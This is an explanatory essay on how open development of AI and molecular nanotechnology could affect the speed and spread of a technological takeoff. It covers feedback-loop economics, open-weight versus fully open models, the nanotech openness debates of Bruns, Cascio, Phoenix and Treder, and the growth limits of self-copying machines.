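# Open-source development in nanotechnology and AI, and its effect on the speed and spread of a technological takeoff

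## What is a technological takeoff, and what can be open about development?

A technological takeoff is a period in which a technology speeds up its own further development, so that progress becomes much faster. People who expect one usually have in mind either advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which could do the research that leads to better AI, or molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by positioning molecules under programmed control. Since about 2000, researchers and advocates have argued over whether developers should work on these technologies in the open, sharing designs, code and findings with anyone who wants them. Much of that argument depends on how people define "takeoff" and "open", each of which has several meanings.

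### Two feedback loops

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Suppose a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating the next AI system. That system arrives slightly sooner and can do 2% of the work on its successor. A later one does 50%, and eventually AI does all of it. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* uses this example to contrast a takeoff with a world in which past AI progress doesn't speed up future progress.

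A loop alone does not produce a takeoff, since most technologies help a little with their own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop has to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher the less computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. (The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) Better algorithms raise AI capability, *C*. More capable AI then helps researchers find further improvements, and so raises the rate at which *A* grows, written *Ȧ*. The strength of each link is an elasticity, ε: the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself when

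ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The product is the AI loop. As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The sum is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and growth fades. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, the 0.8 becomes 1.6, the sum becomes 1.1, and each round of progress comes faster than the last. This acceleration may not last, because a shortage of data, chips or human judgment can weaken the loop again.

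Manufacturing has a simpler loop, in which machines make machines. Today the supply of workers limits this loop. A company that buys a second lathe needs a second machinist, who can't be manufactured, so there is little point in building many more machines, and people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots could do all the work. He found that its physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. That is the maximum rate for 2017 production methods, with nearly everything reinvested. It also assumes AI that can do human jobs at a competitive cost, and Binder did not think current systems were close to that.

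Binder's calculation includes no new inventions. Twice as many robots build twice as many robots, so the doubling time (the time a growing stock takes to double) stays at about a year, and growth is very fast but doesn't accelerate. In the formula above, the sum is exactly 1. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that if the robots also improve robot technology, even slightly, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output and growth accelerates.

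Molecular manufacturing would fit the whole machine loop into one device. Its best-known proponent, the engineer Eric Drexler, envisions a *nanofactory*, a programmable machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that takes in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Arrays of tiny devices inside it would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in a controlled order, building an object from a data file much as a 3D printer does. It could also build another nanofactory. Nobody has built one, and scientists do not agree on whether anyone could. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell that uses the technology's other common name, found no generally accepted proof or refutation of its feasibility. It cites a review by the US National Academy of Sciences that identified no specific flaw in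 Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do.

### When, how fast, and how many

Debates about takeoff often conflate when it starts, how fast it goes, and how many actors share in it, but these can vary separately. A takeoff could start decades from now and finish within a year inside one company, or it could start soon and unfold slowly across many countries.

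Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that it would do so if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI capability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, so the self-sustaining phase has probably not begun, although the figure has been rising. The estimate is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are weak evidence.

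*Takeoff speed* is how long a technology takes to get from one specified capability to a much higher one. People who choose different endpoints can expect the same events and still disagree about whether the takeoff is fast. Tom Davidson, in his work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate 100%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

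A takeoff also faces physical delays. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months, although developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster. Better chip designs take many months to reach factories and replace existing chips, and new chip factories take years to build. A takeoff that runs on software alone could therefore be much more sudden than one that has to wait for new factories.

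The *spread* of a takeoff is how many actors have near-leading capability during it. The narrowest case is a *local takeoff*, in which one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Spread depends partly on speed, since the same head start gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. Binder notes that a two-year lead means four times the production in an economy that doubles every year. At 3% annual growth, it would mean about 6% more. Sharing could also affect speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which organisations that share their improvements can form a self-amplifying research field even when none of them would be self-amplifying alone. Nobody has yet measured this effect.

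All of this concerns what the best systems can do, which is separate from how widely people use them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people then build it into products and workflows; and finally it changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power on a large scale. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

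Forecasts that seem to contradict each other may be about different stages. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute that 69-year gap partly to the wording of the survey questions, so it does not reliably measure how long adoption would take.

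### What a developer can open

Openness is the free sharing of what a developer makes or learns. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes it as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. A developer can share code, scientific results, data, trained models, product designs, safety methods or plans. For example, a laboratory might publish all of its safety research but none of its code.

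The most developed tradition of openness comes from software. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) traces it to two movements. The Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, argued on ethical grounds that users should control their own computing. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, made the practical case that openness is a better way to build software. Both traditions let anyone run, study, change and share a program. *Open source* in this sense means releasing everything needed to study, change and rebuild a product, under a licence that permits this.

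With AI, it is less obvious what "everything" includes. A trained model consists largely of its *weights*, the numerical parameters set during training that determine how the model responds. Many developers release these and little else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls such models *open-weight* and explains why "open source" overstates what users get. People who have the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), but they cannot reproduce it from scratch or check how the developer made it without the training code and data.

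The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* likewise reserves the term for models that come with their code and with information about their training data, but it does not require the data itself. The Initiative reasons that training data is not equivalent to source code, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. Lambert sets a stricter standard and counts a model as fully open only if the developer releases the weights, data and code together. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family, which comes with much of its training data but not all. Outsiders can use *closed models*, such as Claude and GPT, only through the developer's own service.

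| Kind of release | What the developer shares | Current example | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Source code | The Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems | An ordinary computer |
| Open hardware design | Drawings, circuit layouts, parts lists | The Arduino Uno, a small programmable circuit board | Parts, tools and assembly |
| Open weights | A model's trained parameters | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Specialised chips to run it |
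| Fully open AI model | Weights, training data and code | Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2 | Chips to run it, and far more of them to retrain it |

A licence can restrict how people use a model even when its weights are public. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but according to Lambert, its licence requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. He does not count licences with such conditions as open source. It is uncertain how much these licences restrain anyone, because courts have not tested many of them, and Özcan and colleagues note that developers often have little means of enforcing their terms once the weights are public.

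### Free designs and the cost of using them

Once a design is a file, copying it costs almost nothing, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. But as Bostrom points out, even free software benefits only people who have the hardware and skill to use it.

The hardware needed to run a program hardly matters for ordinary software, since most users already own a computer, but it matters a lot for AI. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from 2025, takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on an inexpensive hard drive, but to run at a useful speed the model needs to sit in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200, one of the standard chips for this work, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone require eight chips for each running copy, at tens of thousands of dollars per chip. A developer that wanted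 AI to do its research would need many copies, plus computing power for experiments and for training the next model.

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, publishing an algorithm gives every other developer the leader's *A*, but no chips. Owners of chips and factories would still have an advantage, and which owners benefit would depend on the kind of takeoff. Davidson and colleagues expect a takeoff in software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI algorithms and chips, most likely in the United States. If the takeoff also needed better chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. A takeoff that depended on building chip factories at scale would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

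Physical designs have the same limitation. Anyone can download the files for an Arduino board, but making its processor takes a semiconductor plant. A nanofactory would be unusual because it could copy itself, as well as make other products, from cheap and common materials. The first one might be extremely hard to build, but anyone with a working machine and the design files could then make more, so nanofactories would become nearly as easy to copy as the designs.

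The questions that follow are whether openness makes a takeoff start sooner or run faster, and whether it spreads the takeoff across many actors when fewer actors control the chips, machines and materials. If it does spread the takeoff, a further question is whether that would make the world safer or more dangerous.

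## What are the arguments for and against open-source nanotechnology?

Many of the arguments about open-source nanotechnology began as replies to Bill Joy's proposal to give up part of the research. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the proposal in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. The essay expanded his talk from the previous October, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. It warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, as Dixon (2000) reported in the newspaper column *Manifest Technology*.

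Joy compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. A country needs uranium or plutonium and a large industrial plant to build a nuclear bomb, and other governments can watch for both. He called the newer technologies "knowledge-enabled" because people with the right knowledge could misuse them without such materials or plants. He proposed limiting the pursuit of that knowledge, an approach he called relinquishment.

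Readers disagreed about how much he wanted to give up. A paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) takes him to mean that nobody should develop such technology at all, and reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium. Others thought he wanted strict international control. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from May 2000, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

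The word "nanotechnology" covers two things in this debate. Companies already sell nanoscale materials, such as carbon nanotubes, whose size gives them useful properties. Joy and most of his opponents were more concerned with molecular manufacturing, which does not exist yet. Most of the safety arguments are therefore about a machine, the nanofactory, that nobody has yet shown how to build. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that set out to design and build one, dates the first comprehensive description of a possible experimental route to 2025.

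### Cascio's case for openness

The futurist Jamais Cascio debated Joy in April 2000 and later wrote up his side in *Open the Future* (2004). He uses "singularity" to mean a takeoff so fast that society can't keep up with its own tools. He agrees with Joy that the technologies behind it could be catastrophic, but thinks restricting them would make the danger worse.

He first argues that when governments restrict a powerful technology, the work continues in secret, inside intelligence agencies, corporations and extremist movements that the public cannot oversee. He cites hidden nuclear programmes and bioweapons laboratories that broke treaties. He expects even more cheating with nanotechnology and AI, because he thinks no country would let a rival gain a decisive lead, whatever it had signed. The nuclear and bioweapons cases show that some actors evade restrictions, but showing that restrictions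 fail to reduce the total amount of dangerous work would require a comparison with a world without the treaties.

Cascio argues that if dangerous groups will get the technology anyway, everyone else should understand it too. He reuses Joy's own term to argue that the knowledge that enables an attack also enables the defence. People who know how a harmful device works can look for ways to detect or disable it, and open designs would let millions of people do this instead of a few officials. He accepts that terrorists and dictators would use shared information to make weapons, but replies that they already do so under the existing restrictions, while potential defenders remain ignorant.

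He cites software as evidence that many readers are better than few. He writes that programmers who each want a program to be reliable produce software that is harder to attack than what a company's staff can produce. He adds that people without technical skills can help too. In Folding@Home, tens of thousands of volunteers lent spare time on their home computers to simulate how proteins fold.

Cascio applies this model to a real programme. In early 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would upgrade its air-quality monitoring stations to detect some of the germs that terrorists might release. Analysing the samples took a lot of computing, which limited the number of monitors and the range of germs they could detect. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers, which could check it faster. Any biologist with the time and equipment could then download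 the results and work on a countermeasure.

In this example, openness speeds up detection and research, which consist largely of processing information. Somebody would still have to manufacture a drug or vaccine and deliver it to patients, and having more people read the data would do little to speed that up.

Cascio's argument from software is also stronger for accidents than for deliberate attacks. Most users of a program want its flaws fixed, so a person who finds and reports one helps nearly everyone. A weapon that works as its maker intended has no flaw of this kind. Studying its design may reveal a defence, but it may also show that no good defence exists.

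On the spread of a takeoff, he also argued that monopolies are less likely when everybody understands the products that companies make, and that governments then find it harder to hide what a technology can do. In a 2007 talk he called for an "open-access Singularity". His practical proposals were modest. He wanted publicly funded research placed in the public domain, fewer of the limits imposed on academic publication after the September 2001 attacks, and open software in public institutions. He thought that even partial openness would help.

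### Nanotechnology as a kind of software

Cascio mostly assumed that lessons from software would carry over to nanotechnology. The sociologist Bryan Bruns had already examined whether they would in *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*, which he presented in November 2000 at a conference of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, and published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2001. In January 1995, Sean Jackson had suggested on an internet newsgroup that nanotechnology designers could share their work under free-software licences. Christine Peterson, Foresight's executive director, is credited with coining the software term "open source".

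A molecular manufacturing system would build whatever its instructions specified, so inventing a product would mostly mean writing instructions. Bruns describes this as "making matter like software". If he is right, product designs would be as cheap to copy as programs, and a user who improved one could share the improvement with everyone else. Engineers can also design molecular parts and test them in simulations before any machine exists to build them. Some of the simulation software was already open. Bruns cites a catalogue of chemistry programs in which 204 of the 259 entries were free, at least for academics.

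Companies could have a commercial reason to share. Bruns points out that most software is written by its users for their own purposes and never sold. A company that wants to use nanotechnology might likewise prefer to split the cost of basic tools with others. Of the 34 nanotechnology companies he looked at, four were pursuing molecular assemblers, 13 mainly sold equipment, consulting or contract research, and 17 made nanoscale materials. Most could have earned money while sharing designs, but none had an explicitly open strategy.

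Bruns surveyed actual projects and found less reason for confidence. The mailing list for NanoCAD, an open program for designing molecular machines, received 1,134 messages from about 45 people in almost five years. None of the open projects aimed at molecular manufacturing had grown into a mature, widely used tool. Professional microscopes for work on single atoms were also too expensive for hobbyists. One amateur hoped to build a simple version for under $100, and another had a materials budget of about $1,100. Open designs need testing, which few people outside universities and companies could do in 2000.

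### Licences and patent pools

Developers who give their work away can still set conditions on its use, and those conditions affect whether it stays open. Roger Sayle, for example, wrote RasMol, a program for viewing molecules, as an undergraduate project in 1989. He later gave it away without any conditions, and it spread to more than 15,000 sites. Companies then built commercial products on his code and took his later improvements without sharing their own. Sayle told Bruns that, in hindsight, he should have used a licence that required people to share their changes.

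Bruns expected nanotechnology to combine open designs with proprietary machines for a long time. He compared the main software licences to find one that would permit this without letting companies make the shared designs proprietary.

| Licence | Can a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes? | Can it combine the work with closed parts? | Bruns's assessment for nanotechnology |
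|---|---|---|---|
| BSD-type licences | Yes | Yes | Useful for people who want the widest possible reuse |
| GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) | No | Yes | Suitable for people who want changes shared |
| GNU General Public License (GPL) | No | No | Too strict while most hardware is proprietary |

These licences rest mainly on copyright, which protects code and drawings. Physical devices usually fall under patent law, and a patent owner can stop even independent inventors from making the device. Bruns therefore wanted owners either to license their patents for free or to put them into a *patent pool*. A company that contributes its patents to a pool may use all the others in it, while outsiders have to negotiate and pay for each one, so joining becomes more attractive as the pool grows. People who did not want patents could publish their inventions promptly, which should prevent anyone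 else from patenting them.

### Would openness speed up nanotechnology?

In *Open-source nanotechnology*, the engineer Joshua Pearce (2013) argues that intellectual property law is holding nanotechnology back and that sharing would "accelerate" it. He traces the problem to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities patent the results of federally funded research. Nanotechnology emerged after this change, so universities could patent its basic discoveries from the start. Earlier fields, such as computing and lasers, had developed without heavy patenting of their foundations. Patent offices also struggled with the technical complexity of nanotechnology applications and, in Pearce's account, mishandled many of them.

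The result was a *patent thicket*, a dense set of overlapping claims in which one new product may infringe many patents. Suppose a medical sensor relies on ten patented methods, each with a different owner. If each owner asks for 5% of sales, the company owes half its revenue before it pays for materials or staff. Any owner can also refuse, and the company must pay lawyers to find out whose permission it needs. Pearce calls these transaction costs exorbitant and argues that they prevent people from developing more complex technologies. The problem could reach far beyond one industry because, as Ouellette (2015) notes in *Economic Growth and Breakthrough Innovations*, many fields use nanotechnology.

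Pearce's evidence is the history of the law and the pattern of overlapping claims, which explains how patents could slow research but doesn't measure by how much. *Openness vs. secrecy in nanotechnology* (2010) uses a database of nanotechnology research to test a related question, whether companies that publish more scientific papers also do better at research. It finds that publication strongly predicts how many patents a company obtains. This suggests that openness need not hurt a company's research, but it is weak evidence that openness causes success, since a company with more or better scientists would probably produce more papers and more patents. Patents are also a questionable measure of progress, because Pearce regards many of them as obstacles to it.

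Even if Pearce is right about nanoscale materials, his argument may not extend to molecular manufacturing. Sharing patents speeds up a technology only to the extent that patents delay it. The main obstacle to a nanofactory seems to be that nobody knows how to build one. Patents also expire, usually 20 years after the application, so most claims from the field's first rush of patenting have lapsed or soon will.

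Bruns did not expect openness to bring about a sudden takeoff either. He relied on Ted Kaehler's earlier argument that engineers would have to learn to use molecular machines by trial and error, as with other technologies. On this view, development would take decades unless advanced AI did the engineering. Bruns assumed for his analysis that nanotechnology would advance faster than general-purpose AI, which he acknowledged was debatable, but so far AI has advanced faster.

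### Why Bruns thought openness was safer

In his argument about safety, Bruns assumes that good design could make nanotechnology safe in ordinary use, that nobody could keep it secret for long, and that people would need defences against weapons made with it. The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. If secrecy fails anyway, openness adds little to the long-term danger, and the main question is whether openness improves the defences and the ordinary products.

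Bruns thought openness would improve both. Outsiders could check whether a manufacturer had built in the safety features it promised. A large community would notice faults that the original designers had missed, and could respond quickly when something went wrong. In the abstract accompanying his draft, Bruns concluded that the net effect of openness "would be to enhance safety". Gunderson, in *Open-Sourcing Nanotechnology*, a notice about the draft on Foresight's online forum, wrote that the claim deserved further scrutiny.

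Bruns conceded that openness could make dangerous information available sooner and to more people, and that it could make safety features easier to remove. He answered that designers could make removal difficult. One method is to build machines that stop working without an artificial "vitamin", a substance that does not occur in nature. Another is the *broadcast architecture*, in which the tiny machines store no instructions and act only on signals from an outside computer. Anyone who wanted to remove either dependence would have to redesign much of the machine. Bruns thought that this would stop individuals and groups without advanced skills, although a capable government might manage it.

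Bruns states explicitly that this answer holds as long as advanced AI is not available. His safeguards depend on attackers lacking engineering skill, and an AI that could do expert engineering for anyone who asked would supply it. His reassurance about small groups therefore depends on whether nanotechnology or advanced AI matures first, and on who can use the AI.

He also suggested using open-source licences to enforce safety. A licence could require anyone who modifies a design to keep its safety features, so that the best available tools would all include them. The requirement would influence companies and universities, which have reputations and assets to lose, but would do much less to restrain a criminal who had already downloaded the files. It also fits poorly with the open-source tradition, which lets users change a program for any purpose, even one its author dislikes.

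Bruns considered a partly open design. The software that runs on top of an assembler would be open, but the assembler's core would stay closed and would check that each program is authentic and meets safety codes before running it. He also discussed "nanoblocks", simple prefabricated parts that people could combine into many products but not into a new assembler.

### The restricted nanofactory

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder developed a similar division into a full proposal for control. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the small research and advocacy group they ran, rejected both complete relinquishment and "entirely unfettered development" as irresponsible. They worried most about a nanofactory that anyone could use to make anything. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, list weapons, surveillance networks and microscopic devices for attacking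 people among the things it could make. It could also make more unrestricted nanofactories.

Phoenix and Treder still wanted the first developer to make its nanofactory widely available, so that few people would have a reason to build another. They argued that people would badly want cheap, clean manufacturing, and that if they could not get it legally, a black market would supply it. A second, independent project to build a nanofactory would be easier than the original one, and more dangerous because nobody would control its result.

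Their solution was to control the machine and its products separately. A personal nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven. The devices that assemble molecules would be fixed in place inside it and would depend on its power supply, so they could not escape and operate by themselves. Each time a user wanted to make something, the factory would work through the following steps:

1. It contacts a central controller over a network and asks for permission.
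2. It receives the design from a central library, with a cryptographic signature, a code that an outsider cannot realistically forge.
3. It checks the signature and any restrictions on the design. Some medical tools, for instance, might require a doctor's request.
4. It builds the product, or refuses if the design is not an approved one.

A nanofactory that lost its connection could permanently disable itself. The controller would track each machine's location, detect attempts to open it, and switch off every machine of a given model if somebody found a security flaw. The approved products would include another restricted nanofactory, so people could copy the machines freely without, in theory, spreading the ability to make weapons.

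Ordinary people could still invent things. Phoenix and Treder suggest that designers work with ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms on each side, or a billion atoms in total. A block might contain a motor or a computer, but never the machinery for assembling molecules, so designers could combine blocks into cars or robots but couldn't create a new kind of nanofactory. Software could approve many of these designs automatically, and children could experiment safely with simple kits.

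The plan depends on nobody ever breaking the controls. Phoenix and Treder say that these could probably be made "virtually unbreakable", but acknowledge that a person who found a way around them could build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. The system would therefore have to withstand every attack for as long as it existed. Phoenix and Treder compare its cryptography with methods already in use in smart cards and soon to be used in digital rights management, which controls the copying of films and music. That technology has a discouraging history, since programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, about three years after the discs went on sale. A nanofactory with a permanent connection and tamper sensors would be harder to break into than a disc, but also far more valuable to an attacker.

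The proposal also gives the central controller enormous power, since it would know what people everywhere were making and could stop any of them. Cascio's fear of secretive institutions applies to such a body, and Phoenix and Treder say little in the proposal about who would run it or who could overrule it. Treder's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* shows that they saw the need for a special system to administer molecular nanotechnology (MNT), but they could not point to an existing institution that could do the job.

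### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute preferred professional standards to a central controller. Its guidelines grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, whose participants included Drexler. In the sixth draft, Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, separates ordinary molecular manufacturing from the much more dangerous idea of an *autonomous replicator*. He defines this as a device that contains both of two things:

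- the machinery needed to process materials and build devices like itself;
- the instructions for doing so, and a mechanism that can interpret them.

A machine that lacks either one cannot reproduce independently. Jacobstein writes that a factory component taken out of the production line would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket. Manufacturers would never need an autonomous replicator, so a rule against building one would be little burden to them.

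For systems that can copy themselves with outside help, the guidelines recommend several layers of built-in controls, including the vitamin and broadcast designs that Bruns also discussed. Jacobstein cites Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who identified 137 design properties of self-copying machines, each a possible place for engineers to add a safety feature or a way to switch the machine off. The guidelines also advise against designs that can evolve or use living things as raw material, and Freitas and Merkle endorse that advice in their book.

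Jacobstein has some evidence that voluntary rules can work. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and privately funded researchers continued to submit their plans for review voluntarily. But those researchers wanted to be seen as responsible. In his own guidelines for nanotechnology, Jacobstein accepts that a determined and sophisticated terrorist group might, with considerable difficulty, build an autonomous replicator on purpose, and he calls for regulation, monitoring and defensive systems to address that risk.

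Jacobstein largely agrees with Cascio about tight restrictions. Governments can partly control nuclear weapons by limiting access to the materials, but mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. Countries that obeyed an overly strict treaty would fall behind those that ignored it, and people would disregard rules they found excessive. The guidelines therefore do not make a case for secrecy. They emphasise engineering controls and regulation, whereas Cascio relies mainly on public knowledge.

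### Can people patch a physical product?

Cascio says that dangerous technologies "emerge like computer viruses", and Bruns and Jacobstein use similar comparisons. The analogy matters because software gives defenders an unusual advantage. Once a programmer fixes a flaw, millions of computers can download the fix within hours at almost no cost. But the fix protects only the people who install it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

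Ordinary physical products are harder to fix. If a popular bicycle design has a frame that cracks under load, its designer can correct the file at once, which protects everyone who makes the bicycle afterwards. Existing bicycles stay dangerous until their owners repair or replace them. Home nanofactories would help, since an owner could make a new frame the same day instead of waiting for a recall. They would be less useful against a toxic product that had already worn down into dust, because a corrected design would not remove the dust. Jacobstein warns that people can inhale some nanoparticles, and that these may pass from the blood into the brain.

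A nanofactory with a permanent network connection comes closest to software. Under Phoenix and Treder's plan, the controller could disable every machine with a known flaw at nearly the same time. But this depends on central control and on machines that their owners cannot alter. Most owners of fully open nanofactories would probably accept safety updates, but any owner could delete the code that receives the updates. Quick, universal correction therefore supports the case for restricted nanofactories at least as much as the case for open ones.

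Weapons fit the analogy badly, because a weapon's owner would refuse any correction that made it harmless. Defenders would need a physical countermeasure, such as a detector, a shield or another machine. Widespread nanofactories might let them share a design and produce it locally within hours, which is probably the best version of Cascio's argument. The argument holds only if somebody can find a workable defence, people have enough material and energy to make it, and they finish before the weapon has done its damage. Attackers could use nanofactories too, and they would choose when to start.

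Time would matter most against an autonomous replicator, which could multiply while defenders were still studying it. Jacobstein suggests deploying an "immune system" of defensive machines in advance, which he also compares to antivirus software. He acknowledges that a skilled attacker might turn the machines against the people they protect, as in an autoimmune disease, and that attackers and defenders would keep adapting to each other. Bruns thought that sharing the designs of such defences, which Drexler had called active shields, might improve them, as it often does in computer security, but he considered it far too early to know. He suggested a mixture of open and closed systems.

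The comparison with software thus supports openness best when a fault is accidental and the owner wants to fix it. It gives much less support to publishing the full design of a machine that could make weapons. A published file cannot be withdrawn, and the harm from a weapon might be irreversible, whereas a person can restore wiped computer data from a backup.

### Faster development and wider access

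Pearce's claim that openness would speed up nanotechnology creates a difficulty for people who also want time to prepare. In 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that countries would have to design an international system of oversight before molecular manufacturing arrived. Treder thought this might take as long as twenty years and that the technology could come sooner. If openness accelerated the technology as much as Pearce hoped, it could arrive even further ahead of the oversight. Shared research could also speed up work on defences, but defenders would benefit overall only if it helped them more than it helped the people making weapons. None of these authors measured either effect.

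The two sides disagreed less about spread than their proposals suggest. In *Revolution in a Box*, an interview with Phoenix and Treder, Cascio called their work a reason for optimism. All three wanted ordinary people around the world to benefit from molecular manufacturing. Bruns could accept a closed core inside the assembler, and Phoenix and Treder wanted almost anyone to be able to design products. Their restricted factory would spread production very widely but centralize decisions about what people could produce.

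People still disagreed about who should be able to study, change and copy the nanofactory itself. Partial openness is difficult at this level because an unrestricted nanofactory could copy itself, whereas a leaked car design lets people make only that car. The faster such machines could multiply, the less time anyone would have to respond.

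## How fast can self-copying machines multiply, and do open designs change that?

Suppose a machine can build a copy of itself in a fixed time, and every copy can do the same. If *N₀* machines exist at the start and *d* is the doubling time, the number of machines after a time *t* is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

The exponent, *t/d*, is the number of doublings. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion, whether each doubling takes a day or a year.

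| Doublings | Machines, starting from one | Time if *d* is one day | Time if *d* is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 days | 10 years |
| 20 | About 1 million | 20 days | 20 years |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 30 days | 30 years |
| 33 | About 8.6 billion, more than one per person | 33 days | 33 years |

An open design lets a follower start building machines, but it doesn't supply the ones a leader has already built. Suppose a leader has 1,000 machines when a follower downloads the design and builds its first one. By the same formula, the follower needs about ten doublings to reach 1,000, which takes ten days for the fast machine and ten years for the slow one. If both double at the same rate, the leader stays 1,000 times larger.

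### What stops the doubling

Real machines fall behind this curve as soon as something they need runs short. For machines that double in number every day, that could be electricity. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) estimated that a nanofactory would use up to 250 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram it made. He assumed a nanofactory weighed eight kilograms, so each copy would need up to 2,000 kilowatt-hours. At the upper figure, a large one-gigawatt power station could supply about 12,000 copies a day.

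If the available power were enough to build only 12,000 machines a day, a population that started with one machine and doubled daily would reach that limit on the fifteenth day. It could then no longer double, and after a month there would be about 208,000 machines instead of a billion.

More power stations would raise the limit, but making a nanofactory for every person on Earth would still take about 16,000 terawatt-hours, roughly half the electricity the world generates in a year. The machines would probably have to build their own power supply as they spread. Phoenix estimated that four square miles of solar collectors could replace the one-gigawatt station.

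Imported parts can limit a slower machine in the same way. For example, a machine might double in number every year and make everything except its four electric motors. If motor companies can spare four million motors a year, the population can grow by at most a million machines a year, a limit it reaches in its 21st year. Over two decades, though, the motor companies could foresee the demand and build more factories, whereas a power company couldn't build a new station in a fortnight. Dependence on outside suppliers is also one reason the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small project could outgrow the rest of the economy.

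### Phoenix's nanofactory

Phoenix's paper describes how to combine more than 200 quadrillion *fabricators* into a nanofactory that makes objects people can use. Each fabricator would be about 200 nanometres across and could assemble molecules under computer control and build another device as complex as itself. Phoenix did not design the fabricator but assumed that somebody already had a working one.

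Each fabricator would build one block about its own size. Simple machinery would then join eight blocks into a block twice as wide, join eight of those, and so on, until the product was about ten centimetres across. Joining would take little time, so one production cycle would last about as long as a fabricator needed to make one block.

Nobody knew how long one copying cycle would take. Phoenix started from a design by Ralph Merkle that would have taken 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle's design was slowed by sending instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid, and he calculated that the mechanism could run ten times faster without that limit. Phoenix settled on a cycle of three hours, which he called "plausible, though not defensible". He also mentions that Merkle thought much higher speeds might work, which would cut the cycle to about 15 minutes.

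The factory would make four kilograms per cycle, about half its weight. Phoenix allowed extra cycles for awkwardly shaped parts and for replacing blocks damaged by background radiation, and concluded that the factory could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Drexler had proposed faster growth. GiveWell's list of capabilities from his 1992 book *Nanosystems* includes a production system that doubles its capital in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

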